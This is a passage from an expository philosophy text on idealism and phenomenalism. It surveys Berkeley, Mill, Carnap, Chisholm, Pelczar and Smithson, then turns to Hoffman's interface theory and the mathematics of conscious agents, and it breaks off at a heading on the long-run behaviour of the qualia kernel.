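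Berkeley used "idea" for anything we perceive by the senses, such as a color or a feeling of hardness. On his view, a die is a combination of such ideas. When we say that it is hard and square, we are explaining what we mean by "die", and there is no further thing underneath that has the hardness and squareness. He denied only the existence of this further thing, which philosophers called matter, and thought the rest of mankind would never miss it.

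Berkeley also distinguished real things from imaginary ones. We can imagine the sun at will, but when we open our eyes in daylight we cannot choose what to see. The ideas we get through the senses are also stronger, more orderly and more coherent than the ones we make up. He concluded that another mind, God, produces these sensory ideas in us, and that the laws of nature are the rules by which God does so.

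Claims about things that nobody perceives can still be true. Nobody sees the earth move through space, yet Berkeley accepted that it does. He took this to mean that we would see it moving among the planets if we were in the right position, and astronomers had good reason to think we would.

Berkeley was less conservative about causes. He held that ideas are inert and only minds can act, so the fire we see does not burn us. It is a sign that warns us of the pain God will produce if we get closer. He thought we can still say that fire heats, because we should "think with the learned, and speak with the vulgar", as people who accept Copernicus still say that the sun rises. But "the sun rises" is strictly false, and Berkeley admitted that useful phrases may be false. So he reduced fire to ideas but eliminated its power to heat. Anyone who thinks this power is part of what fire is will say that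 he eliminated more than he admitted.

An idealist could go further and say that there are experiences but no physical objects. Chalmers's definitions allow this position, but most idealists want to explain what tables and electrons are.

### Appearance or hidden nature

Idealists explain this in two ways, which Chalmers calls anti-realist and realist. For an anti-realist, a physical fact consists in its appearing to obtain. Roughly, there is a tree in the courtyard because it appears to observers that there is one. Anti-realists have to refine this to allow for hallucinations and unobserved trees, usually by appealing to normal appearances, possible appearances, or appearances to God.

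For a realist idealist, a tree exists whether or not it appears to anyone. It is true that there is a tree because something has the structure, and does the things, that scientists attribute to trees. The idealist adds that this something consists of experiences. These need not be experiences of a tree or resemble anything a human has ever felt.

Anti-realist idealism resembles Carnap's attempt to translate all statements into statements about immediate experience, while realist idealism resembles Kim's functional reduction. A realist idealist defines mass by its causal role and proposes that an experience plays that role. According to Chalmers, the familiar objections to idealism mostly apply to the anti-realist kind, and philosophers have not examined the realist kind nearly as closely.

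### Whose minds are basic?

Idealists also disagree about which minds everything else depends on. Chalmers distinguishes three views. Macro-idealists say everything else depends on the minds of humans and perhaps other animals. Micro-idealists say it depends on the minds of the smallest physical things, such as quarks and photons. Cosmic idealists say it depends on a single mind, which may be that of the universe or of a god. Some idealists combine these views. The table classifies five idealists, largely following Chalmers.

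| Idealist | Basic minds | Anti-realist or realist? |
|---|---|---|
| George Berkeley (1685–1753) | Ours and God's (macro and cosmic) | Anti-realist, if appearances to God count |
| Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) | "Monads", simple mind-like substances (mainly micro) | Depends on the interpretation |
| John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) | Ours (macro) | Anti-realist |
| Donald Hoffman, cognitive scientist | "Conscious agents" of unspecified size | Anti-realist about the objects we perceive, realist about what lies behind them |
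| Bernardo Kastrup, philosopher | One universal mind (cosmic) | Realist |

Berkeley needs God partly to explain how objects continue to exist when no person perceives them. A chair in an empty room still exists, he says, if some other mind perceives it. The chair is then independent of our minds, but not of every mind.

Leibniz is hard to classify because his monads may include minds as large as a person's or larger. On some interpretations, matter consists in what the monads perceive, which would make him an anti-realist.

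Mill called matter a permanent possibility of sensation. On this view, a rock on Mars exists because people who went to the right place would have experiences of a rock. But a fact about what people would experience is not a fact about any actual experience, so if a view makes such facts basic, Chalmers counts it as only a qualified idealism.

Hoffman holds that the objects we perceive exist only as experiences, and that the objective world behind them consists entirely of conscious agents. Chalmers finds it unclear whether all of these agents are roughly the size of people and animals. If they are, Hoffman has few resources for explaining the order in our experiences. If some are tiny, or one is cosmic, he has more, and his view combines agents of different sizes.

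Kastrup compares the universal mind to a person with dissociative identity disorder, and each of us to one of that person's personalities.

In *The View from Everywhere*, Yetter-Chappell (2025) tries to preserve Berkeley's idealism without relying on God. She argues that physical reality is a vast unity of experiences, containing the experience of every point from every possible perspective. On this view, laws like those of physics govern the unity, so a chair persists when we leave the room.

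### Dualism, panpsychism and neutral monism

Dualists think that mind and matter are both basic, and most think that they affect each other. Their view is easy to confuse with idealism when the effects are dramatic. For example, the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness collapses the quantum wave function, the mathematical description of a system that may be in several states at once, so that the system ends up in just one of them. Chalmers points out that the usual version of this idea is dualist, because consciousness acts on a wave function that is not itself mental, though people sometimes sum it up by saying that observation creates reality. An idealist has to say that the wave function consists in something mental.

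Panpsychists think that consciousness is everywhere in the physical world, and that even fundamental particles may have simple forms of it. This is not enough for idealism, which says that everything basic is mental. Someone who thinks that an electron's mass and charge are experiences, and that its position in space is not, is a panpsychist but not an idealist. Philosophers disagree about exactly where to draw this line. According to Chalmers, Robert Adams thinks that a world of minds in non-mental space would be "mere panpsychism", while Galen Strawson seems willing to call it idealism. An idealist can also reject panpsychism. Berkeley, for example, thought that tables consist of ideas but do not have ideas themselves.

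Neutral monists agree with idealists that there is only one basic kind of thing, but they say it is neither mental nor physical, and that both minds and matter consist of it. Kant's "transcendental idealism" also falls outside the definition. He held that the world we can know depends on the mind, but he did not claim that the unknowable reality behind it is mental.

### Why believe it?

One motive for idealism is that we know our own experiences more directly than anything else. A person who seems to see a cherry may be dreaming, but is still having an experience. Descartes thought such knowledge was beyond doubt, while Chalmers, as Mørch notes, claims only that it is highly certain. If the cherry is something beyond our experiences, a skeptic can ask how we know that it exists. Berkeley thought he had removed this question by holding that someone who sees, feels and tastes the cherry has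 found the cherry itself, and that there is no hidden object about which the senses could mislead them.

He also had a quicker argument, on which he said he was content to rest his whole case. He argued that nobody can conceive of a tree that exists without being perceived or thought of, because anyone who pictures a tree with nobody nearby is thinking of it. The argument fails because it shows only that nobody can think of a tree without thinking of it. The same is true of anything, including things that would exist even if nobody had ever thought of them.

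The fact that we know experience directly also does not show that experience is basic. People knew about heat long before they knew about the molecules that explain it. Starting from experience does give the idealist a base whose existence is hard to doubt, which is an advantage under the fourth test for a reduction, but the idealist still has to derive the physical world from it.

Realist idealists usually begin with a claim that Bertrand Russell defended in the 1920s, that physics describes only the structure of matter and not its inner nature. Physicists tell us that a thing with more mass is harder to accelerate and attracts other things more strongly. They tell us which charges attract and which repel. If we ask what the thing is that does all this, they can only tell us more about what it does. The rules of chess are similar, since they say how a bishop moves but not whether it is made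 of wood or ivory. From here, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Physics describes only what physical things do and how they are related.
2. Whatever does these things must also have some nature of its own.
3. Experience is the only such nature that we know of.
4. So the nature of physical things may be experience.

Some philosophers reject the second step and hold that the physical world is only structure. Others accept it but think that matter has a non-mental nature we have never encountered. According to a review of his book *A World for Us*, John Foster replies that if we know only the role of whatever causes our perceptions, we can't rule out that it is mental, and the believer in matter has to assume that it isn't. But this argument leaves the question open, so an idealist who relies only on it is also making an assumption.

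The difficulty of fitting consciousness into the physical world persuades some philosophers that everything is mental. If experiences are the things that have the causal powers physicists describe, a headache need not compete with a brain state to be a cause, as it does in Kim's exclusion argument. Consciousness can then have physical effects without any gap in the physical causes and without being reduced to something else. But this helps with a human headache only if the basic experiences somehow make up the headache, and it is not clear how they could.

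This reasoning leads only as far as panpsychism, since some basic properties might still be non-mental. The third motive, simplicity, leads people from panpsychism to idealism. As Chalmers presents it, a world with one kind of basic property is more unified than a world with two, and nobody has to explain how the two kinds interact. We also have some idea of what an experience is like, whereas it is unclear what a non-mental inner nature would be. Smart appealed to simplicity in support of physicalism, to argue that sensations are brain processes. Which view is simpler depends on how many basic facts each needs, as well as how many kinds of basic fact.

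### How many philosophers agree?

The latest figures are in *Survey Results*, from a survey that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, ran in October and November 2020. It invited 7,685 philosophers, mainly faculty members in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey. Of the 1,764 who answered the question about the external world, 6.6% accepted or leaned toward idealism, 5.4% skepticism and 79.5% non-skeptical realism. Of the 1,733 who answered the question about the mind, 51.9% accepted or leaned toward physicalism and 32.1% non-physicalism. A separate question on consciousness offered dualism, panpsychism and three other theories, but not idealism.

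The 6.6% may not include everyone who thinks that the world is fundamentally mental. Chalmers, who helped run the survey, pointed out that the 2009 version, which used the same wording, allowed for only the anti-realist kind of idealist. A philosopher who thinks that the physical world is mental in nature but exists independently of observers could reasonably choose either "idealism" or "non-skeptical realism". The 2009 survey found 4.3% for idealism, and Chalmers doubted that a better question would have raised the figure much. The higher figure in 2020 is not a sign of growing support, because that survey covered a broader group and counted answers differently. In comparable departments, counted in the same way, the figure went from 4.3% to 4.0%.

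Micro-idealism probably has the least support. In 2020, 2.0% of the 1,092 philosophers who answered a question about other minds accepted or leaned toward the view that some particles are conscious. Chalmers says he knows of no philosopher who is committed to micro-idealism.

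## Can physical objects be reduced to actual and possible experiences?

Phenomenalists hold that physical facts consist in facts about actual and possible experiences. Berkeley came close to this view, but he relied on God to perceive whatever people do not. Later phenomenalists mostly replaced God's perceptions with the experiences people would have under the right conditions.

Mill gave the view its classic form in 1865, when he described physical objects as permanent possibilities of sensation. Someone who looks at a table has sensations that soon pass, but the possibility of having similar ones lasts as long as the table does (Riley 2023, *Michael Pelczar, Phenomenalism*). These possibilities also change when nobody is watching. Mill's examples are a fire that goes out while we sleep, ending a possibility of warmth, and corn that ripens in our absence, bringing a new possibility of food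 (quoted in Pelczar 2019, *Defending Phenomenalism*). Mill thought that because the possibilities outlast our sensations, we come to imagine something beyond all sensation.

### Carnap's construction

Mill did not show how to translate sentences about tables into sentences about sensations. Carnap tried to do so in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), using a tool that Mill had lacked, the translation of whole sentences. Quine (1969) explains in *Epistemology Naturalized* that one can translate a whole sentence about bodies without identifying the bodies with anything. For example, "The average family has 1.9 children" means that the number of children divided by the number of families is 1.9, so one can translate it without identifying any family as the average one.

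Carnap defined the senses and their qualities from a person's momentary experiences and a single relation between them, remembered similarity. Vision, for example, is the sense whose qualities vary in five ways, two for position in the visual field and three for color. This part of the work passes the first test for a reduction because the definition does not mention eyes or light.

The physical world was harder to reduce to experience. Carnap represented each place at each moment by four numbers and gave rules for assigning colors and other qualities to these points. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) summarizes the plan as choosing the laziest world that fits our experience. If you see a red book, look away, and then see it again, the lazy assumption is that the book stayed red in the meantime.

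Quine objected that this is not a reduction even in principle. Carnap's rules fill in the whole map at once and redraw it as new experiences come in. They provide no way to translate a single statement, such as that red is at a certain place and time, into a statement about experiences. Carnap never defined "is at" in terms of experience, so he never stated the bridge that the second test requires.

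### Translating "There is a table next door"

In the 1940s the American philosopher C. I. Lewis (not the David Lewis who defended the identity theory) and the British philosopher A. J. Ayer tried to analyze statements about objects one at a time. They used conditionals about which experiences would follow which others. Take the statement that there is a table next door. A first attempt might be "If you went next door and looked, you would see a table." But this mentions a room, a moving body and a table, so the phenomenalist has to restate it in terms of how things would seem:

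1. If you had the experience of getting up and walking through the door, you would probably then have the visual experience of a flat brown shape on four thin uprights.
2. If you then had the experience of walking around it, the shape would probably seem to narrow and widen in a certain order.
3. If you then had the experience of reaching out and pressing down, you would probably feel something hard and smooth.
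4. If you had the experience of leaving and coming back an hour later, you would probably have experiences like the earlier ones.

The list continues for every route, viewpoint, kind of lighting and observer. Even these sentences are shorthand, since "the experience of walking through the door" stands for a long description of changing colors, shapes and feelings in the legs, and that description cannot contain the word "door". The description must also start from the experiences you are having now, because walking through a door in another house could feel the same.

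### Chisholm's objection

In 1948 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued that no list of this kind could be a translation. Bolender (1998), in *Factual Phenomenalism*, explains the argument with an example from C. I. Lewis:

1. Suppose that "There is a doorknob in front of you" means the same as some set of statements about experience. Then it must entail every statement in the set.
2. C. I. Lewis's candidate for one of these statements is that if you seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to start grasping it, then in all probability you would have the feeling of touching one.
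3. If the statement about the doorknob entails this conditional, the conditional is true whenever there is a doorknob in front of you, whatever else is true.
4. But you might be paralyzed and hallucinating the movements of your hands. There could then be a doorknob in front of you, and you could seem to see it and reach for it, with little chance of feeling it.
5. So there can be a doorknob in front of you when the conditional is false, and the statement about the doorknob does not entail it.

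The same goes for other objects. "The only book in front of you is red" does not entail that you would probably see red if you seemed to see a book, because the book may be under a strong blue light.

The natural fix is to translate a longer statement, "There is a doorknob in front of you, and you are not paralyzed or hallucinating." But "you are not paralyzed" is a statement about a body, so the phenomenalist has to translate it too. Any experience that might show that your nerves are healthy, such as hearing a doctor say so, could itself be a hallucination. Ruling that out requires adding another physical condition, which also needs translating, so the translation never ends.

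A phenomenalist might answer that C. I. Lewis's conditional holds only "in all probability". Seeming to see and grasp a doorknob could make the feeling of touching one probable, even if the same experiences together with paralysis make it improbable. But if this probability depends only on the experiences, it is the same whether or not there is a doorknob, so it can't make the statement about the doorknob true. If it also depends on the doorknob, the translation has to mention the doorknob, which it was supposed to avoid.

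Quine gave a more general reason for the failure. An astronomer who predicts that a planet will appear at a certain point in the sky relies on assumptions about telescopes and the atmosphere as well as the planet's orbit. If the planet does not appear, she can give up any of them. Experience therefore tests our beliefs as a group, and a single sentence about an object does not imply particular experiences into which we could translate it. Quine concluded that we should regard physical objects as irreducible posits, which we accept because they help us organize experience.

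### Phenomenalism without translation

Most philosophers thought these arguments refuted phenomenalism. But scientists don't require a reduction to provide translations, as the case of temperature showed. Bolender points out that physicalism survived a similar objection, about octopus pain, when many physicalists retreated to the claim that the mental supervenes on the physical. He thinks phenomenalists can likewise claim that the physical supervenes on the mental.

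Bolender claims that all the truths about the experiences people have in a world, together with all the truths about the experiences they would have if they had certain others, determine every physical truth about that world. He thinks this holds even if nobody can pair sentences about experiences with sentences about physical objects. He borrows an analogy from David Armstrong. A nation is nothing more than people related in certain ways, but someone can understand that the United States entered the Second World War without knowing which members of Congress decided what.

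On this view, only the whole book of experiences settles any physical fact, so Bolender can accept Quine's point. Ayer thought that a modest stretch of experience could be enough. If his telephone seemed to turn into a flowerpot, he would still say that there had been a telephone. Bolender replies with a case in which a voice from nowhere predicts that baby chicks with miniature umbrellas will emerge from a crack in the earth. The voice is right about this and much else, and then announces that no physical object has ever existed. Anyone who had these experiences should at least begin to doubt that the telephone existed.

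Bolender's version avoids Chisholm's argument, but it does less than a reduction should. He does not show how any entry in the physical book follows from the book of experiences, whereas the gas law can be derived from the kinetic theory by a calculation anyone can check.

### Illusions

Phenomenalists have to explain how experience can mislead us. They usually say that an object exists only if experiences of it fit together with other actual and possible experiences. Smithson (2025), in *The Phenomenal Construction of Ordinary Objects*, imagines a judge who knows every experience that anyone has or would have. If you hallucinate a book, the judge also knows that your friend sees no book there, and so concludes that there isn't one. We already detect illusions by comparing experiences, so the judge would catch every illusion that anyone could detect.

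For Smithson, experiences fit together in the required way if human beings who had all the evidence would recognize that they do. Smithson gives no further rule, so the bridge principle is partly unstated, but the account is a reasonable description of how we use words like "book".

Some illusions might be impossible to detect. Suppose a demon causes all our experiences, and every possible experience is just as we take it to be. Most philosophers would say there are no tables in this situation, but a phenomenalist has to say there are. Smithson argues that if we learned we were the demon's victims, we would eventually go back to talking about tables as before, and that the best explanation is that we would still be saying true things. Pelczar adds that a world of brains in vats connected to a computer is different, because someone there could in principle see the vats, so the possible experiences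 differ from ours.

### The earth before there were observers

Berkeley relied on God to explain the existence of objects before there were people, as well as objects in empty rooms. He thought that God had always had the ideas of all things, and that the creation in the Bible was when they became perceptible to creatures. He said that if he had been present, he would have seen things come into existence in the order the Bible describes.

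A phenomenalist who doesn't appeal to God can keep only the last part of this answer. The earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, long before anyone existed to observe it. On Mill's view, the fact that its surface was once molten is the fact that an observer would have had experiences of molten rock. But an observer with a body would have burned up, and the phenomenalist would also have to translate the presence of that body into facts about experience. A conditional that mentions only experiences is no easier to write, because the conditionals about the table next door start from what you are experiencing now, and there was no experience on the early earth to start from.

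Pelczar (2022), in *Phenomenalism*, tries to solve this problem with what he calls an ideal space-time. As Riley describes it, this is a possible world with observers at every point of view. Pelczar asks which ideal world ours would most likely belong to if it belonged to any. On his account, a fact about the early earth is a fact about what observers in that world would experience.

The proposal accommodates the distant past, but it implies that for billions of years the universe consisted of unrealized possibilities of experience. Pelczar accepts this, and he counts it as an advantage of his view that a world physically identical to ours could exist without anyone being conscious. Berkeley could not allow such a world, because he thought physical things consist of actual ideas. Pelczar still calls it mental, because he counts a fact as mental if we can describe it using only terms for experience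 and neutral terms such as "cause" and "possibility". An idealist drawn to the view because nothing is more certain than actual experience may wonder whether that reason still supports it if the physical world could exist without any experience.

### The explanatory objection

Chalmers thinks the most important objection is that phenomenalists cannot explain why possible experiences are so orderly. A table one meter wide takes up about 28 degrees of your field of view from two meters away, 14 degrees from four meters and 6 degrees from ten. If the table exists independently of these experiences, its width and some geometry explain the figure at every distance. Phenomenalists can't give this explanation, because they think the table's being one meter wide consists in the experiences following this pattern.

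Each conditional is then a basic fact. Even if we consider only sight, 1,000 viewpoints, ten kinds of lighting and every second of a single day give 864 million conditionals about one table. These conditionals match one another, as well as what your friend would see and what you would feel. The ordinary view explains the match with one object, but phenomenalism leaves it unexplained. Phenomenalism therefore does badly on the fourth test, because its base is far more complicated than the world it is supposed to explain.

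Phenomenalism also seems to lose the neuroscientist's explanations. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, who was reportedly more impulsive afterwards. In *Sensorama*, a review of Pelczar's 2015 book of the same name, Simon says physicalists and dualists can point to the damage to Gage's brain, and asks how a phenomenalist can explain why an experience of a rod coming toward him led to stronger impulses.

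### Pelczar's reply

Pelczar replies that phenomenalists can accept any explanation that scientists give. For example, the Mississippi delta exists because the river slows down as it enters the Gulf of Mexico and drops its silt and sand there. On his view, the river, the silt and the delta are all potentials for experience, and the earlier potentials give rise to the later ones by natural law. The rod and Gage's brain are also potentials for experience, so a phenomenalist can say that the rod damaged the brain and that the damage made Gage impulsive.

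This is a good answer to Simon's question about Gage, but it leaves much of Chalmers's objection unanswered. The explanation of the delta shows how one set of possibilities leads to a later set. It assumes that the possible experiences of the river from different viewpoints already fit together, and explaining each earlier stage requires the same assumption, back to the beginning.

In his 2015 book, Pelczar argued that the conditionals that make up the basic laws of nature and the initial conditions necessitate all the others. Chalmers answers that this smaller set is still enormous, because a law of physics, restated in terms of experience, becomes the claim that things would seem to obey the law wherever anyone looked. According to Chalmers, Pelczar concedes that this complexity is a disadvantage but thinks that views that posit a separate world behind our experiences have worse problems.

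Pelczar no longer treats a possibility of experience as a conditional with one experience in the "if" clause and another in the "then" clause, so he says that Chisholm's argument does not apply to his view. He also identifies physical objects with potentials for experience, as Place identified sensations with brain processes, without claiming that statements about objects can be translated into statements about experiences. On his view, a gold brick is a potential for gold-brick experiences that fit together with all the other potential experiences. He models such potentials on radioactivity. A radon atom has about a 50% chance of decaying within four days, and as far as physicists know, nothing more basic about the atom explains this. In a world where the chance is 90%, only half the atoms might still decay in that time, by a gigantic fluke. The same events would then happen there as here,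 yet the potentials would differ, so the events do not determine the potentials. Pelczar concludes that potentials can be basic.

The radon argument makes it hard to object to basic potentials as such, but potentials for experience differ from radioactivity in two ways. First, one number describes the potential to decay of every radon atom of the same kind, whereas a phenomenalist needs separate potentials for each rock, with its own shape and position. Second, a radon atom's potential to decay belongs to the atom, while Pelczar's potentials for experience belong to nothing. His argument shows that other features of the atom need not determine its potential to decay, but not that this potential could exist without the atom.

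A phenomenalist could try to get by with a single potential, by saying that experiences tend to occur just as they would if current physics were true of a world around us. This is short only because the phenomenalist borrows the physicist's description of the world. The first test requires describing the base without relying on the target, and without physics the description becomes as long as before. Simon finds a similar circle in *Sensorama*. Pelczar explains an experience "as of" a tomato as the kind that people typically have when they perceive a tomato, and he explains perceiving a tomato in terms of experiences that fit together in the right way. A short law about experiences alone would avoid the difficulty if physics followed from it. Some theorists have looked for such a law in the form of a probability law for first-person states.

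Pelczar also argues that phenomenalists need fewer assumptions than their rivals to explain the regularities in our experience. They do need fewer kinds of thing, since they posit no matter behind all possible experience. But they need many more basic facts, and the explanatory objection is about the number of facts. Riley, who is sympathetic to Mill, thinks Pelczar should not be competing on explanation at all. On his reading, Mill only described the regularities and denied that we can know what produces them. This position is consistent, but it gives no grounds for saying that whatever produces them is mental.

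### Adding a cause behind the experiences

Phenomenalists can meet the explanatory objection by admitting that something else causes our experiences to be orderly. Smithson does this in his 2025 paper by assuming that fundamental physics describes an independent reality. On his view, trees and tables consist in actual and possible experiences, and the underlying reality causes those experiences to fit together. This view is compatible with physicalism about everything except such objects, so it does not support idealism unless the underlying reality is also mental.

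Chalmers thinks positions of this kind are not entirely stable. Once we say that something causes all our experiences of tables, there is some pressure to say that tables are that thing. In *Phenomenalism or the Causal Theory of Objects*, Fumerton (2025) considers whether a causal theory of objects is more plausible than Pelczar's phenomenalism.

An idealist can hold that a mind causes the order in our experience. The British philosopher John Foster argued in *The Case for Idealism* (1982) that ultimate reality contains nothing physical. He held that the physical world is the "logical creation" of natural constraints on human sense experience, which limit which experiences we can have and in what order, so that we seem to live among lasting objects in a common space. On his view, the existence of a physical world consists in our experience being organized this way. Foster later argued that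 God organizes our experience, and Chalmers places Foster in Berkeley's tradition.

If God arranged everyone's experiences according to one plan, that would explain why your possible experiences of a table match your friend's. But to give everyone the right experiences, God would have to keep track of where the table is, how the light falls on it, and what its atoms would do under a microscope. The complexity that phenomenalists could not explain would then be in God's mind, and the laws of physics would be whatever God chose, so we could not derive them from anything we know about God. A plan that included every table and atom, with the right relations between them, would also have the whole structure of the physical world. It would then be hard to say why tables consist in our possible experiences rather than in the thoughts of God that produce them.

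## How would physical objects be reduced to mental agents?

Foster relied on God to give everyone experiences that fit together. In the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz proposed that reality consists of countless monads, and on one reading physical objects are how monads appear to one another. A monad is simple, meaning it has no parts. Leibniz thought it contained only perceptions and a tendency to pass from one perception to the next, which he called appetition.

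Leibniz used a thought experiment to argue that perception must belong to something without parts. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged until you could walk into it like a mill. Inside, you would find parts pushing on one another and nothing that explained a perception.

Leibniz held that monads never affect one another and that their perceptions agree because God arranged this in advance. He gave no rule for working out which changes of perception make up the fall of a stone, so his proposal has no counterpart to the equation linking temperature with molecular energy.

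Hoffman, Prakash and Prentner (2023) try to supply the mathematics for this reduction in *Fusions of Consciousness*. They liken their "conscious agents" to monads, except that conscious agents act on one another. They first argue that our senses hide reality, then propose that reality is a network of these agents.

### Perception as an interface

*Objects of Consciousness* (Hoffman and Prakash, 2014) compares perception to a computer's desktop. A blue rectangular icon lets you open, copy or delete a file, but the file is not blue or rectangular. The icon is useful partly because it hides the computer's inner workings. Hoffman and Prakash think that space and time are our desktop and that physical objects are icons on it. On this view, a cobra is an icon but is still dangerous, just as dragging a file's icon to the trash can still lose you real work.

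Hoffman (2020), in *Realism Is False*, gives the example of virtual-reality tennis. You and a friend put on headsets and seem to hit a ball back and forth. You each perceive a separate ball, and a computer coordinates the two. You could close your eyes, drop the ball and still know where to look for it, so being able to do this does not show that a ball exists when nobody perceives it. Hoffman accepts that something exists independently of us, as the computer does in the game.

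He has two reasons for thinking ordinary life is like this. Some physicists doubt that space and time are fundamental, and he argues that evolution would not have given us accurate perceptions. Vision scientists usually assume the opposite, because ancestors who saw the world accurately should have had more children.

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), which Hoffman co-wrote, tests this assumption with an imaginary animal that eats "stuph" and sees only light gray and dark gray. If more stuph is always better, an animal that sees light gray when there is a lot of stuph knows where to feed. But if a medium amount is best and both extremes are bad, as with oxygen for us, the animal does better if it sees light gray for medium amounts and dark gray for everything else, although its colors then no longer put amounts of stuph in order.

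What selection favors therefore depends on the payoff function, which assigns each state of the world a value for survival and reproduction. Perceiving the true order pays if the payoff function preserves that order, so Prakash and colleagues count how many functions do. With n amounts and m possible payoffs, there are mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ functions that reach the highest payoff at least once. Of these, they calculate that the number that preserve the order, either rising or falling, is

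2 × (n + m − 2)! / [(n − 1)! × (m − 1)!]

With five amounts and five payoffs, that is 140 of 2,101 functions, or about 1 in 15. With ten of each, it is about 1 in 67,000, and the proportion approaches zero as the numbers grow. Prakash and colleagues prove similar results for three other structures, involving rearrangements, rotations and probabilities. They conclude that natural selection almost surely does not favor perceiving the true structure of the world.

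A related theorem, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, compares a strategy that estimates the true state of the world and acts on that estimate with one that only maximizes expected payoff. The second does consistently better. Suppose a berry of a certain color is 60% likely to be food, which gains 5 points, and 40% likely to be poison, which loses 20. A forager that acts on the likelier possibility eats the berry. A forager that weighs both possibilities leaves it alone, because the expected payoff of eating it is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5 points. This is a good reason not to act on a single best guess, but the second forager also needs the right odds of poison, so the example gives no reason to think that successful perceivers lack information about the world.

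### Do many goals favor the truth?

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, object that animals have more than one goal. They describe a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water, but whose food lives mostly in fresh water. A frog that could tell only whether water was moderately salty would be good at choosing where to lay eggs and bad at finding food. If its perception does not change with its goals, the frog does best by perceiving saltiness roughly as it is.

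Berke and colleagues tested this by simulating populations of 1,000 creatures that saw each of 11 quantities of a resource as one of two colors. The creatures foraged for 100 rounds, and those with higher payoffs tended to leave more offspring. After 1,500 generations with a single task, the most common way of seeing preserved the order of the quantities in only 8% of the simulations. It did so in most simulations with 200 tasks and in 97% with 2,000. In a separate set of simulations with only two tasks, order-preserving perception won every time when the tasks' payoffs were very different.

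Hoffman and colleagues reply that these creatures always see a given quantity in the same color, whereas people can perceive one thing in several ways at once, as when someone both sees and strokes a kitten. Attention can also bring out further details. But Berke and colleagues had considered creatures that perceive along several dimensions. They argue that such creatures could tailor each dimension to one or a few tasks only if tasks did not greatly outnumber dimensions. People have a huge number of tasks. For example, someone might want a tree branch as firewood, a weapon, a walking stick or a splint.

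The theorem about payoff functions also depends on treating every function as equally likely. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the unbiased choice and say that any other weighting would need a justification. Berke and colleagues justify a different weighting by arguing that similar quantities usually have similar payoffs, because otherwise there would be no point in perceiving the quantity. Most of the functions counted vary at random, so they are poor models of the payoffs that shaped our senses. The theorem also considers only one payoff function at a time, but the frog's two payoffs together separate fresh, moderately salty and very salty water, which neither does alone.

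Prakash and colleagues respond to the suggestion that perception might be nearly accurate by arguing that a payoff function close to preserving a real structure is also close to preserving countless structures that do not exist. This may show that selection does not favor truth as such. But Percy (2024) points out in *Reflections on Fusions of Consciousness* that imperfect perception can still be partly accurate. For example, the frog that can tell three kinds of water apart knows something about the water.

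None of this refutes idealism. The perceptions of Berke's simulated creatures preserve an order among quantities, but the simulations do not show what kind of thing has those quantities. An idealist can accept that our perceptions get much of the world's structure right and add that the things with this structure are minds. So Hoffman's idealism does not need the interface argument, and the argument would not establish idealism even if it succeeded. He and his colleagues admit that they cannot learn from evolutionary theory what lies behind the interface, and that they "must take a leap" to say anything about it.

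### Does the argument undermine itself?

It seems odd to use evolution to show that organisms are only icons, because biologists learned about evolution by looking at organisms. Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, counts this kind of self-refutation among the theory's most serious problems. Prakash and colleagues reply that they need only the abstract process of variation, selection and retention, which does not have to involve DNA or bodies. Hoffman and colleagues add that the argument applies to the senses, not to logic and mathematics. Reasoning correctly about payoffs is an advantage, since two bites of a pear are worth more than one.

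The philosopher Philip Goff raises a different problem, in a passage that Hoffman and colleagues quote. We judge what other people feel from their faces and behavior, and this ability also evolved. If we should distrust our senses because they evolved for survival and not for truth, we should also distrust our judgment that a crying person is sad, or that other people are conscious at all. Goff thinks this consequence is absurd and so rejects the argument. The Psychonomic Society commentary *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* similarly argues that the interface theory ends in solipsism, the view that we can know only that our own mind exists.

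Hoffman and colleagues answer that they do not infer other minds from evolution. The theorem shows that our senses are an interface, and they propose separately that conscious agents lie behind it. This position is consistent, but it gives other minds the same standing as a new particle proposed by a physicist, so we should believe in them only if the theory explains enough. Hoffman and colleagues also say that believing other people to be zombies would probably harm our survival. This cannot justify believing in other minds, because they argue that a belief or perception can aid survival without being true.

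### What a conscious agent is

Hoffman and colleagues begin with two assumptions, that there are conscious experiences and that there are probabilistic relations among them. They define a conscious agent as a collection of six things:

- X, a set of possible experiences.
- G, a set of possible actions.
- W, the possible states of the world, meaning the whole network of agents, including this one.
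- P, the perception kernel, which gives the probability of each experience for each state of the world.
- D, the decision kernel, which gives the probability of each action for each experience.
- A, the action kernel, which gives the probability of each state of the world for each action.

Strictly, X, G and W are measurable spaces, meaning that each set comes with a list of the events that can be assigned probabilities, such as "the experience is red or green". P, D and A are Markov kernels, so the probabilities they give depend only on the present state. If the sets are finite, a kernel is a table of probabilities in which each row adds up to 1.

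The agent has an experience, chooses an action, and thereby affects the network, which then gives it a new experience. By combining the three kernels, one can work out the probability that any given experience will follow any other, without mentioning actions or the world again. Hoffman and colleagues call the result the qualia kernel, Q, after the philosophers' word for felt qualities:

Q = DAP

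When the sets are finite, this is ordinary matrix multiplication. For each action and each state of the world, we multiply the probability of the action given the present experience, the probability of the state given the action, and the probability of the next experience given the state. Then we add the products.

For example, take an agent with two experiences, red and green, two actions, and a world with two states. The numbers here are invented:

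- D: after red, it always takes action 1. After green, it takes action 1 with probability 0.2 and action 2 with probability 0.8.
- A: action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8, and action 2 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3. Otherwise the result is state 2.
- P: state 1 produces red with probability 0.9, and state 2 produces red with probability 0.4. Otherwise the result is green.

If the agent is now experiencing red, it takes action 1, so the world goes into state 1 with probability 0.8 and state 2 with probability 0.2. The probability that the next experience is red is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

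If it is now experiencing green, the probability of state 1 is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. The probability that the next experience is red is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. So Q is:

| Experience now | Next is red | Next is green |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Green | 0.6 | 0.4 |

### The long run

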